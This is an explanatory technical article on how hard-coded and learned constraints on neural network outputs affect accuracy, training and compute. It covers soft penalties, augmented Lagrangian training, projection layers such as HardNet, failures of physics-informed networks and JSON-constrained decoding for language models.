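# Capability costs of hard-coded and learned constraints on neural network outputs

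## What hard and soft constraints are, and how their cost is measured

A constraint on a neural network is a rule that the network's outputs must obey. For example, a torque command must not exceed the motor's maximum, a portfolio must not invest more money than the fund holds, and an answer that another program will read must be in a fixed format. A hard constraint is built into the network, or into the procedure that turns the network's raw results into an answer, so that no output can break it. With a learned constraint, engineers train the network to follow the rule and accept that it will sometimes fail.

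Either kind of constraint may make the network worse at its task, or slower. The architectural safety tax is the capability or efficiency that an AI system would lose if its designers built a safety property into its structure. Measurements of constrained networks give some evidence about how large that loss would be, and how much of it would come from the property itself and how much from the technique for building it in.

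### Outputs, losses and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines input numbers with many adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce output numbers. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses the economic dispatch problem as its running example. Grid operators in the United States solve this problem every five minutes to decide how much power each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Conventional optimisation software can solve it, but a network trained to imitate the software is much faster. The network's input is the demand at each point of the grid, and its output is one number per generator.

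The loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. Here it could be the distance between the network's schedule and the one the software found. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight increases slightly. Each training step computes an output and its loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are θ − α·∂L/∂θ, where θ is the old weights, L is the loss and α is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

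Nothing in that procedure refers to a rule. If the training examples all obey one, the network learns it only approximately, which is not good enough for many purposes. Van Hentenryck reports that plain networks tested on six grids, the largest with 30,000 connection points, kept each generator within its own range but did not balance supply and demand in any test schedule. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports a similar result for a model of a distillation process. An unconstrained network fitted the validation data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but still violated the known equations of the process by about 0.24.

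### Feasible sets and violations

For a given input, the feasible set is the set of outputs that satisfy the constraint. In the dispatch problem, it contains every schedule that adds up to the demand and keeps each generator within its limits. A hard constraint guarantees that the output is in the feasible set for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. A learned constraint does not guarantee this. Its most common form is the soft penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the violation. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that a penalty acts during training and does not guarantee that outputs satisfy the constraint once the network is in use.

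The violation is the amount by which an output breaks a constraint. If a power schedule must meet a demand of 100 megawatts but adds up to only 90, the violation is 10 megawatts. For an output y, the violation of a constraint h(y) = 0 is |h(y)|, and the violation of a constraint g(y) ≤ 0 is max(0, g(y)), which is zero when the output complies. When there are many constraints, a single figure can mislead, because tiny breaches of fifty constraints may have the same average as a large breach of one. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) therefore reports the worst violation, the mean violation and the number of broken constraints.

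A simple calculation can make the dispatch rule a hard constraint. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts, three generators can produce at most 60, 40 and 40, and the network proposes 40, 30 and 20. The proposal is 10 megawatts short, and the generators have 50 megawatts of spare capacity between them, so each one's output is raised by a fifth of its own spare capacity, to 44, 32 and 24. Van Hentenryck describes a repair layer that does this arithmetic as the network's last step, and a similar layer for reserve capacity. Networks trained with these layers came on average within 2 per cent of the lowest possible cost on all six grids.

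Constraining text requires a different mechanism. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it outputs a probability for every possible next token. For example, a program might need a customer's name and age in JSON, a notation that stores data as labelled fields between braces. A schema specifies the required fields and the type of value each one takes. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes JSON Schema as a language for writing such specifications. The feasible set is every string that fits the schema, so it excludes an ordinary English sentence that gives the correct name and age.

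A constraint is learned if a developer asks for JSON in the prompt or fine-tunes the model on examples of it. The hard version is constrained decoding, in which the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero at each step and rescales the rest. An output usually either fits the schema or doesn't, so benchmarks report a compliance rate, the share of outputs that fit.

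Compliance is a poor measure of a constraint's capability cost, because an output can satisfy the constraint and still be wrong. A valid JSON document can have the wrong value in every field. In Min and Azizan's numerical example, a network whose output must be less than 1 can comply perfectly by always producing the same constant.

### The cost of the rule and the cost of enforcement

Suppose a network has to output a single number y, and its loss is (y − 2)². The best output is 2, with a loss of 0. If a rule limits y to at most 1, the best allowed output is 1, with a loss of 1, and no method that obeys the rule can do better. The cost of the rule is this increase in loss from 0 to 1, which occurs because the rule excludes the best output.

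A particular method may do worse. If some layer keeps the network safely inside the limit but leaves it at y = 0.8, the loss is 1.44. The additional 0.44 is the cost of enforcement, and a better method could win it back. So the total splits into two differences:

- cost of the rule = (lowest loss inside the feasible set) − (lowest loss anywhere)
- cost of enforcement = (loss of the method) − (lowest loss inside the feasible set)

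The cost of the rule depends on the task as much as on the rule. If the loss had been (y − 0.5)², the limit would have cost nothing, because the best output already obeyed it. A rule can also have a large measured cost without reducing capability. Without the requirement that supply meet demand, the cheapest power schedule runs every generator at its minimum. Compared with that schedule, the balance rule costs nearly the entire fuel bill, but the cheaper schedule would not meet demand.

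A soft penalty makes the split less clear, because the network can lower its task loss by violating the constraint. If we add 9·max(0, y − 1)² to the loss in the example, training settles at y = 1.1. The task loss there is 0.81, below the minimum of 1 for any method that obeys the limit. The entire reduction comes from exceeding the limit by 0.1, and a different penalty weight would change both the violation and the task loss.

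Min and Azizan report all the quantities for one case, in which networks had to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. A lower objective value means a better solution.

| Method | Objective | Worst equality violation | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0.0 | none | 1,182 ms |
| Unconstrained network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 78 s | 0.32 ms |
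| Penalised network | −13.13 | 0.4 | 78 s | 0.37 ms |
| Network with built-in constraints | −14.10 | 0.0 | 1,344 s | 6.69 ms |

The solver's answer stands in for the best feasible output, though a solver isn't guaranteed to find the best one on a non-convex problem like this. The network with built-in constraints falls 13.33 short of the unconstrained one. The rule itself accounts for 13.15 of that, and enforcement for 0.18. A perfect method would have lost almost as much, so someone who compared only the two networks would be wrong to blame hard constraints for halving performance. The penalised network did worse on the objective than the one with built-in constraints, and still broke all fifty equality constraints by small amounts.

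Outputs that violate constraints can score better than the true optimum, so researchers have to account for violations when they compare scores. Min and Azizan report violations alongside the objective. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, do the same and also treat any score better than the feasible optimum as equal to it. Van Hentenryck assigns violations penalty prices based on those of a real grid operator and adds the penalties to the cost of the schedule. By that measure, the plain networks were on average between 45 and 136 per cent worse than optimal, depending on the grid and the form of training.

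### What a constraint can cost

Most papers report the loss as lower accuracy or a worse objective value. The extra compute is the easiest effect to see. In the table above, the built-in constraints made training take about 17 times as long and inference about 20 times as long, though inference was still far faster than the solver.

Training can also become less reliable. The simplest way to enforce y ≤ 1 is to replace any raw output above 1 with 1. Suppose the right answer for some input is 0.5 and the raw output is 5. The final output is 1, which is wrong, but moving the raw output to 4.9 or 5.1 would not change it, so this example provides no gradient for lowering the raw output. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, call this gradient saturation. It arises because the layer maps many different raw outputs to the same feasible point.

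A constraint can improve or worsen performance on new inputs. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points from the middle of a curve's range and tested them over the whole range. The fitted curve had to stay out of certain regions. The plain network had a mean squared error of 1.85, the penalised one 2.36 and the one with the built-in constraint 0.16. The true curve obeyed the rule, so the rule excluded no correct outputs, and it supplied information about the parts of the range with no training data. In cases like this, the constraint improves performance overall. A safety rule that excludes useful outputs would not have this advantage.

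### Four models, four answers

The capability lost to a constraint differs across four models. The unconstrained model loses none but breaks the rule, while the penalised model loses some and still breaks the rule a little. The other two both obey it. Engineers add a correction to one after training and train the other with the constraint in place. These last two can perform differently, but they give the same result in the one-dimensional example, where moving y = 2 to the nearest permitted value gives 1, the best one available.

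The permitted output nearest to a network's unconstrained output is not necessarily the best permitted output. Grontas and colleagues construct a problem in which the output may be at most x, where x is the input. The unconstrained optimum is x + 2, so a network trained without the limit learns to output x + 2, and projection onto the feasible set moves that to x. But the best permitted output is x − 2, on the other side of a hump in the objective. They also give a problem that has an optimum only when the limit applies, so an unconstrained network's outputs diverge to infinity and there is no meaningful output to correct.

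The difference is large in practice too. On a benchmark of the same size and type as Min and Azizan's, Grontas and colleagues trained one network with penalties, projecting its outputs only at the end, and another with the projection throughout. After about 8 seconds of computing each, the first network was 2.2 per cent from the optimum on average and the second was 0.2 per cent away. More training reduced the second network's gap to 0.07 per cent but did not improve the first's.

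Schneider and Kuhn's third option was to attach the layer to a pretrained network and then continue training. Without further training, the gap to the optimum was 23.7 per cent. With it, the gap fell to 2.9 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent of a network that had the layer from the start. The 23.7 per cent figure comes from a slightly unfair test, because the layer shifts even outputs that already comply and they did not design it to correct a finished network. But RAYEN, an older layer that leaves compliant outputs unchanged, showed the same pattern, with a gap of 17.6 per cent before further training and 3.6 per cent after. Adding a hard constraint to a finished network without further training is therefore likely to overestimate the loss in performance several times over.

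*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the cost for language models as performance when the model answers freely minus performance when it must answer in a format such as JSON. Almost any answer can be written in JSON, so the cost of the rule should be close to zero and nearly the whole format tax should be a cost of enforcement. That cost has two possible sources, the request for JSON in the prompt and the masking of tokens during generation. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of it to the mask. Only one of its three models, Qwen3-8B, was also tested by Lee and colleagues. Comparing only free answers with masked ones could not have separated the effect of the request from that of the mask.

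*STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) compared a hard and a learned version of the JSON constraint on one small model, Qwen3-4B, whose task was to extract data from reports. The hard constraint, masking, raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema by 3.1 points, but lowered the share of correct individual values by 2.2 points and added about 9 per cent to the median response time. The learned constraint, fine-tuning, raised schema validity by 7.1 points and value accuracy by 21.9 points, with no slowdown. The fine-tuning data taught the model the extraction task as well as the format, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the constraint. Fine-tuning the same model on three other JSON datasets reduced both schema validity and value accuracy to below those of the model without fine-tuning.

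## Soft penalties and training under constraints

A soft penalty needs no special layer and little extra computation, so it is the natural baseline for judging how much built-in constraints reduce a network's capability. But the heavier penalties needed to reduce violations can make a network harder to train.

### The penalised loss

Training with a soft penalty minimises the sum

task loss + λ × (violation)²

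where λ is a positive number that sets how heavily violations count. In the earlier example, the task loss was (y − 2)² and the output could be at most 1, so the sum is (y − 2)² + λ·max(0, y − 1)². Above the limit its slope is 2(y − 2) + 2λ(y − 1), which equals zero at y = 1 + 1/(1 + λ). The earlier weight of λ = 9 left a violation of 0.1, and λ = 99 leaves 0.01. No finite λ brings the violation to zero. The squared penalty is almost flat very close to the limit, so a tiny violation reduces the task loss by more than it adds in penalty.

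A larger λ also increases the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes), which is 2(1 + λ) above the limit. With a step size of α, each training step multiplies the distance between y and its resting point by 1 − 2α(1 + λ). The distance shrinks only if α is below 1/(1 + λ). With a larger α, y keeps jumping back and forth across the limit.

| λ | Resting point | Violation | Curvature | Step size must be below |
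|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

Small steps slow the learning of outputs that have no penalty. Suppose the network has a second output, z, with a task loss of (z − 3)² and no limit. For y, a steeper slope makes up for the smaller steps, but z uses the same step size and its curvature is 2 whatever λ is. With λ = 9 and α = 0.05, each step removes 10 per cent of the error in z. With λ = 99 and α = 0.005, each step removes only 1 per cent. Mathematicians call a problem with such unequal curvatures ill-conditioned. Here, cutting the violation tenfold makes training z about ten times slower.

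One way to avoid this is to leave the violation unsquared. *Multiple shooting for training neural differential equations on time series* (2021) describes penalties of this kind as exact, because a large enough finite weight can give the same solution as the constrained problem. In the example, λ·max(0, y − 1) puts the minimum at exactly y = 1 for any λ of 2 or more. However, the penalty's slope changes abruptly at the limit, so fixed-size steps overshoot it, and the engineer doesn't know the threshold of 2 in advance.

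### Setting the weights automatically

That threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss would fall if the limit were relaxed. If we add μ(y − 1) to the task loss and set μ = 2, the sum is smallest at y = 1, which satisfies the constraint. Training can find μ automatically. After each weight update, the software replaces μ with max(0, μ + η(y − 1)), where η is a second step size, so μ rises while the output is over the limit and falls when it is under.

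Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared fixed penalty weights with a multiplier updated during training. In their classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 hit the target. Those runs reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Updating the multiplier added 5.2 per cent to the training time on this task and 1.6 per cent on a larger one.

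These results aren't evidence against the squared penalty above. The fixed weights multiplied the constrained quantity itself, so the penalty still applied after the model had met the target, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties that apply only to violations from their criticism. They also concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. Their broader objection is that choosing a weight doesn't set a limit on acceptable violations. A developer who wants a language model to give no unsafe responses may end up with one that gives a few but is slightly more helpful, without anyone having decided to accept that tradeoff.

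Multipliers alone can also fail. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with an upper limit on sin x. When the limit is 0.5, the best permitted x is π/6, but adding c·sin x to the loss doesn't give this answer for any value of c. The minimum is at x = π/2 if c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at x = 0 if c is above 1, which meets the limit but has a needlessly high loss. Plain multiplier updates do not converge on this problem, but a damped version finds the right answer at every limit tested.

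The damped version is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell introduced in 1969. It uses a multiplier and a squared penalty together. For a constraint h(y) = 0, the loss becomes

task loss + μ·h(y) + (ρ/2)·h(y)²

and after each round of training, μ increases by ρ·h(y). In the one-dimensional example, h(y) = y − 1 and ρ = 18 gives the same penalty as λ = 9. Starting from μ = 0, the first round ends at y = 1.1, so μ rises by 18 × 0.1 to 1.8. The second round ends at 1.01 and μ rises to 1.98. The third ends at 1.001. The violation falls tenfold each round while the curvature stays at 20. A penalty alone would need a curvature of 2,000 to get as close.

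Dener, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Training neural networks under physical constraints using a stochastic augmented Lagrangian approach*, used the augmented Lagrangian method to train a network that replaces a slow calculation in fusion simulations. The network predicts the effect of particle collisions, and its outputs must conserve mass, momentum and energy. A simulation runs thousands of collision steps, so small violations add up, and the team wanted an average violation of at most 10⁻⁶. Without constraints, the median violation was about 10⁻³. A fixed penalty with a hand-tuned weight was only slightly better. The augmented Lagrangian reduced the median to 10⁻⁶, and the network's predictions were also more accurate after the same number of passes through the data.

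The training data obeyed the conservation laws, so the constraint itself should not have reduced accuracy. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the multipliers, because Dener and colleagues also reset the learning rate after every pass in the augmented Lagrangian runs, which may have helped.

When the method applies a constraint separately at many points, each point needs its own multiplier. This increases memory use and training time, so *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) advises choosing constraints selectively. The factor ρ is also the multiplier's step size, and *An adaptive augmented Lagrangian method* (2023) warns that using one value of ρ for every constraint can destabilise training.

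Even adaptive penalties fail on some hard problems. In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) tested an augmented Lagrangian network, which uses such penalties. On an aircraft design problem, 99 per cent of its outputs met every constraint, but the designs scored worse than those from the best method. On a power-grid problem with 576 constraints, none of its outputs were acceptable. The worst violation averaged about 11, compared with 0.0015 for their own method, which combines adaptive penalties with a projection step. Their method took nearly four hours to train, compared with 78 seconds for the augmented Lagrangian network.

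### An early test on human poses

Engineers had long used constrained optimisation on smaller models, where it usually worked better than penalties. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) found that it did not work better than penalties on deep networks.

Their network estimated a person's pose, given as the three-dimensional positions of 17 joints, from a single photograph. They used 162,008 images of people walking, 80 per cent of them for training. Six constraints required the body to be symmetrical. The left and right upper arms had to be the same length, as did the forearms, thighs and calves. The two shoulders had to be equally far from the chest, and the two hips equally far from the pelvis.

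The soft version added the squared violations to the loss. The hard version replaced each constraint with a linear approximation around the current weights, then looked for a step that reduced the loss and satisfied all the approximations. This meant solving a system of equations with an unknown for each of the network's millions of weights. The team used a technique that solves such a system without storing it in full.

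They ran both versions with two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every weight, and Adam adjusts it separately for each. Soft constraints with Adam gave the best combination of accuracy and small violations, and hard constraints with SGD came close. Soft constraints with SGD were very sensitive to λ and to the step size, but with Adam they still worked at large values of λ. Hard constraints worked poorly with Adam, possibly because Adam's running average of past gradients conflicts with the correction for the constraints.

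The soft versions took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds per training step. The hard versions took 3 to 32 seconds with SGD and 103 seconds with Adam. Márquez-Neila and colleagues reported an average slowdown of 10 to 100 times. The hard versions still did not satisfy the constraints exactly, even on the training images.

They attribute this to working with only a small subset of the constraints at a time. Six constraints on each of 128 images make 768 per step, and the next step uses a different set, so it can violate constraints that the previous step satisfied. Many of the constraints are also nearly identical, because similar images give similar equations. Two nearly parallel lines may cross far away, and a method that must satisfy both linear approximations will jump to that crossing point, where the approximations no longer hold.

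To check this explanation, they built an artificial problem with a million variables, in which the goal was to find the point nearest to a given one that lay on the surfaces of 200 high-dimensional spheres. Each sphere had a radius of 10, and their centres were very close together, so the constraints were almost the same but slightly incompatible. Each step used a random 20 of them. The soft method reduced the violations smoothly. The hard method behaved erratically, and its steps often increased violations of the constraints they were meant to satisfy. In a two-dimensional version with two circles, the hard method reached the point where they cross if it used both circles at every step. This supports the explanation by showing that changing subsets can cause the problem, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause in the pose network.

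The study is weak evidence about built-in constraints. Márquez-Neila and colleagues imposed their constraints during training, and the finished network could still produce asymmetrical outputs for new photographs. Even their hard version was therefore a learned constraint by the definition used here. They did not test a built-in version, which might predict one forearm length and use it for both arms. This would make unequal forearms impossible without requiring the optimiser to handle thousands of equations.

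Other papers also call constraints "hard" even when an output can break them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Trust-Region Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2024) counts even the penalty method as hard-constrained. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) groups growing penalties and augmented Lagrangians with exact enforcement by the architecture. A finding that hard constraints are slow or inaccurate may therefore not apply to constraints that an output cannot break.

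### When penalties damage training

The best-studied failures of soft penalties are in physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and outputs a physical quantity u, such as temperature. Researchers often train it without examples of the solution, so nearly everything it learns comes from penalties. The loss measures how far u is from satisfying a known equation at a set of sample points, plus how far it is from the known starting values and boundary conditions.

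In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed that training with a soft penalty can fail on very simple equations. One is the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a wave along at speed β without changing its shape. If the wave starts as sin x, the solution is sin(x − βt). The networks learned this solution when β was small, but at β = 30 their relative error was 0.897, almost as bad as outputting zero everywhere. The correct solution satisfies the equation exactly, so all of the error came from how the constraint was enforced rather than from the constraint itself.

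Changing the weight on the equation did not solve the problem. A larger weight made the loss more irregular and harder to minimise, while a smaller one made it easier to minimise but gave solutions that did not satisfy the equation. The same architecture succeeded with a different training schedule, so the network was not too small. Krishnapriyan and colleagues first trained it at a low β, then raised β in stages, starting each stage with the network weights from the previous one, and the error at β = 30 fell to 0.020. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, they trained on successive short time intervals, and the error fell from 0.935 to 0.024.

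Researchers still disagree about the cause. Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought the optimiser was getting stuck in a poor region of the loss. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the failure to a mismatch in scale between the boundary and equation terms, a form of the weighting problem described above.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, instead attribute these failures to rounding. Neural networks normally use 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The optimiser stops when its progress becomes very small, and rounding at this precision made it stop too early. Switching to 64-bit numbers cut the error on the convection equation at β = 50 from 0.690 to 0.006, and on the Allen–Cahn equation, which has sharp transitions, from 0.972 to 0.016. When they switched a network that had already failed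 to 64-bit numbers and continued training, its error dropped steeply without the loss first rising, which is hard to explain if the network had been trapped in a local minimum.

But higher precision isn't always enough. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trained a 64-bit network on a wave equation using 144 sample points instead of the usual 10,201, and it failed. The network satisfied the equation at the sample points but not between them. The training loss cannot measure this overfitting because it covers only the sample points. Similarly, a penalty close to zero at the end of training doesn't show that a network obeys the rule on other inputs.

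Andersen and Matsubara added another soft penalty, on how quickly the equation's error changes from place to place, to stop the network from satisfying the equation only at isolated points. Combined with 64-bit numbers, this reduced the average relative error on the convection equation at β = 50 to about 0.000005 using 800 points, whereas Xu and colleagues had reached 0.006 with 10,403. For the Allen–Cahn equation, Andersen and Matsubara agree that the original failure was in optimisation, since the errors at the sample points and elsewhere rose and fell together, and higher precision fixed it. Soft penalties therefore seem to have at least two separate problems, and the early results made them look much worse than they had to be.

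Another remedy is to build part of the rule into the network. If u must be zero at x = 0 and x = 1, for instance, multiplying the network's output by x(1 − x) guarantees this and removes a term from the loss. *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) enforces fixed boundary values exactly and leaves the rest of the physics as penalties. It argues that better weights and training schedules ease the problems of soft penalties but cannot remove them while every condition remains soft. No penalty can guarantee that a condition holds, but the claim is too strong when applied to accuracy, because Andersen and Matsubara kept every condition soft and still reduced the error to a few parts in a million.

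## How projection layers affect accuracy and generalisation

A projection layer replaces any network output that breaks a rule with a permitted one, usually the nearest. For many rules, a short proof shows that this replacement can't make the prediction less accurate.

### The nearest permitted point

Suppose a factory has a 10-kilowatt supply and two machines, which use 3 and 4 kilowatts for each unit they make per hour. A network sets their hourly outputs, y₁ and y₂, which must satisfy 3y₁ + 4y₂ ≤ 10. The network's raw output is (4, 2), which would need 20 kilowatts.

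We can write the rule as a·y ≤ b, where a = (3, 4), b = 10 and a·y stands for 3y₁ + 4y₂. The raw output (4, 2) exceeds the limit by a·y − b = 10. Moving along a changes a·y more than an equally long move in any other direction, so the shortest way back to the limit is along a. Subtracting t·a from y lowers a·y by t‖a‖², where ‖a‖ is the length of a, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. To remove the excess, t must be 10/25 = 0.4. The nearest permitted output is therefore (4, 2) − 0.4·(3, 4) = (2.8, 0.4), which uses exactly 10 kilowatts.

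An output that already complies should stay where it is, so the full formula is

projected y = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

Control engineers used this formula before Min and Azizan built on it in HardNet. Both a and b can depend on the network's input. With several inequalities, there is generally no such formula, so finding the nearest point requires solving a small optimisation problem for every output.

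### Why the error cannot grow

Suppose the correct answer in the factory example is (1.2, 1.6), which also uses exactly 10 kilowatts. The raw output is √(2.8² + 0.4²) = 2.83 away from it, and the projected output is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 away.

A projection layer replaces the raw output y with the nearest permitted output p. If the set of permitted outputs (the feasible set) is closed and convex and contains the true answer t, then p is never farther from t than y is. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and closed if it includes its boundary.

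1. For any s between 0 and 1, the point p + s(t − p) lies on the line from p to t, so it is permitted.
2. Its squared distance from y is ‖y − p‖² − 2s(y − p)·(t − p) + s²‖t − p‖².
3. No permitted point is closer to y than p, so this can't be less than ‖y − p‖². Hence 2(y − p)·(t − p) ≤ s‖t − p‖² for every positive s, however small, which means that (y − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0.
4. Expanding the raw error gives ‖y − t‖² = ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖² − 2(y − p)·(t − p), which is at least ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − t‖².

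The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved. In the factory example, the raw squared error is 8 and the layer moves the output by 2, which leaves a squared error of 4. Min and Azizan prove the same result geometrically. The triangle joining y, p and t has an angle of at least 90 degrees at p, so the side from y to t is the longest.

The proof compares one network's outputs before and after projection, whereas most experiments compare two separately trained networks, one with the layer and one without.

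### Where the guarantee stops

A network that predicts wind direction might have to output a point on a circle of radius 1. The circle is not convex, because the straight line between any two of its points leaves the circle. If the true answer is (1, 0) and the raw output is (−0.1, 0), projection moves the output to the nearest permitted point, (−1, 0), and increases the error from 1.1 to 2.

Projection can amplify errors when a constraint equation is nonlinear in the outputs. In *Learning Under Laws*, Singha (2025) projects a network's solutions to fluid equations onto the set that obeys the physical laws, and states that the projection "cannot amplify errors" if the set is convex or locally convex. Singha considers this condition a good approximation for most physical constraints. The approximation is reasonable near a gently curved surface, but projection can still amplify errors when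 the raw output is far from the surface.

The proof also depends on measuring error as straight-line distance. In the factory example, projection reduced the total distance but tripled the error for the second machine, from 0.4 to 1.2. If that machine's squared error is given ten times the weight, the weighted total rises from 9.4 to 17.0. Using the same weights to define the nearest point would restore the guarantee.

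Networks that predict probabilities need additional measures of performance. *SLP-ProbHard* (Bekele and D'Oria, 2026) compared two such networks on an artificial problem whose outputs had to satisfy fixed linear equations. One network projected its predictions, while the other generated them from 8 free variables in a way that allowed only valid outputs. Both networks' predictions always satisfied the equations. The second network had a lower mean squared error, but the projected network's prediction intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the intended one.

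### HardNet-Aff and universal approximation

Some layers move outputs to a permitted point that is not the nearest, because it is cheaper to compute. HardNet-Aff, Min and Azizan's layer for several linear constraints, is one of them. Each constraint sets a lower and an upper limit on a weighted sum of the outputs, so that l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one sum. The layer calculates

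projected y = y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The terms in brackets measure how far each sum is below its lower limit or above its upper one, and A⁺ converts those amounts into changes to the outputs. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, each sum changes by the amount in brackets. Sums that were outside their limits move to the nearest limit, and the rest stay the same.

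HardNet-Aff keeps the sums in the other constraints fixed when it corrects a violation, which can move the output further than necessary. For example, suppose y₂ may be at most 0 and y₁ + y₂ at most 5, and the raw output is (0, 1). The nearest permitted point is (0, 0), but HardNet-Aff keeps the total at 1 and moves to (1, 0). If the true answer is (−1, 0), the raw output's error is 1.41, the nearest point's is 1 and HardNet-Aff's is 2. Nearly parallel constraints make this worse. If the second constraint were 0.1y₁ + y₂ ≤ 5, the layer would move (0, 1) to (10, 0) to correct a violation of 1.

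Min and Azizan prove that HardNet-Aff can increase the error to at most K = 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖ times the raw error, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector of length 1. K grows without limit as constraints become parallel.

They use this bound to prove a universal approximation theorem. The classical version states that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as required. A constraint could destroy this ability, but Min and Azizan show that networks with HardNet-Aff can still match any continuous function that obeys the constraints. To get within a distance ε of the function, take a plain network that is within ε/K and add the layer. The theorem has these conditions:

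- For every input, at least one output satisfies all the constraints.
- No row of A is a combination of the others, so there can't be more constrained sums than outputs.
- The inputs come from a closed, bounded region, and A varies continuously with the input. Together with the previous condition, this keeps K finite.

They prove a similar theorem for HardNet-Cvx, which handles any convex set by using a solver to find the nearest point.

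In principle, a large enough network can make the accuracy lost to enforcement as small as required. The theorem does not limit the accuracy lost to the rule itself, because it covers only functions that already obey the constraints. It also does not give the size of network needed. If K is 100, the argument requires a plain network 100 times as accurate as the final one.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right weights, and these layers can make gradients vanish. The physics-informed networks that failed on the convection equation were large enough to represent the solution, but ordinary training didn't find it. Even a network that could match the true function everywhere may be wrong where it has no training data.

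### A rule that covers inputs without data

In the curve-fitting test described earlier, Min and Azizan drew the 50 training points from inputs between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested the networks on inputs between −2 and 2. They repeated the test with training data from the whole range. The table gives the mean squared errors for both versions and includes DC3, an older method that takes a few gradient steps after each prediction to reduce violations.

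| Method | Error, data from the middle | Worst violation | Error, data from the whole range | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalised network | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet-Aff | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In the regions without data, the rule's bound is close to the true value. At x = 2, the true value is −2 and the rule requires at most −1.5. At x = −2, the true value is 5 and the rule requires at least 5.

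The penalised network couldn't use this information, because its penalty applied only at the 50 training points. Calculating a violation doesn't require a label, so the penalty could also have covered unlabelled inputs from the whole range. Without a comparison against a network penalised that way, the test doesn't show how much of HardNet-Aff's advantage came from the constraint being hard and how much from applying it in more places.

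With data from the whole range, HardNet-Aff's error was slightly higher than the plain network's, at 0.06 compared with 0.04. The difference is about twice the standard deviation across five runs. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the 0.06 error came from a separate network trained with the layer in place. Adding the layer to the plain network after training would have kept the error at 0.04 or below, since HardNet-Aff chooses the nearest permitted point for a single output and the true function obeys the rule.

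### Regressions with known equations

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* tests KKT-Hardnet, a projection layer for nonlinear constraints. The layer searches for the nearest permitted output by solving the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at a constrained minimum. If the set of permitted outputs is non-convex, these equations can also hold at other points, so the layer may return a permitted output that isn't the nearest.

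The table shows mean squared error on validation data. The units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Plain | Penalised | KKT-Hardnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonlinear equation | 123.5 | 606.6 | 75.9 |
| One equation, linear in the outputs | 12.5 | 100.4 | 7.9 |
| Distillation, four linear equations | 0.00019 | 0.00065 | 0.00015 |
| Distillation, six equations | 0.00000004 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
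| Blending streams that contain sulphur | 67.8 | 71.3 | 92.3 |
| An inequality that is false for the data | 0.028 | 0.965 | 0.986 |

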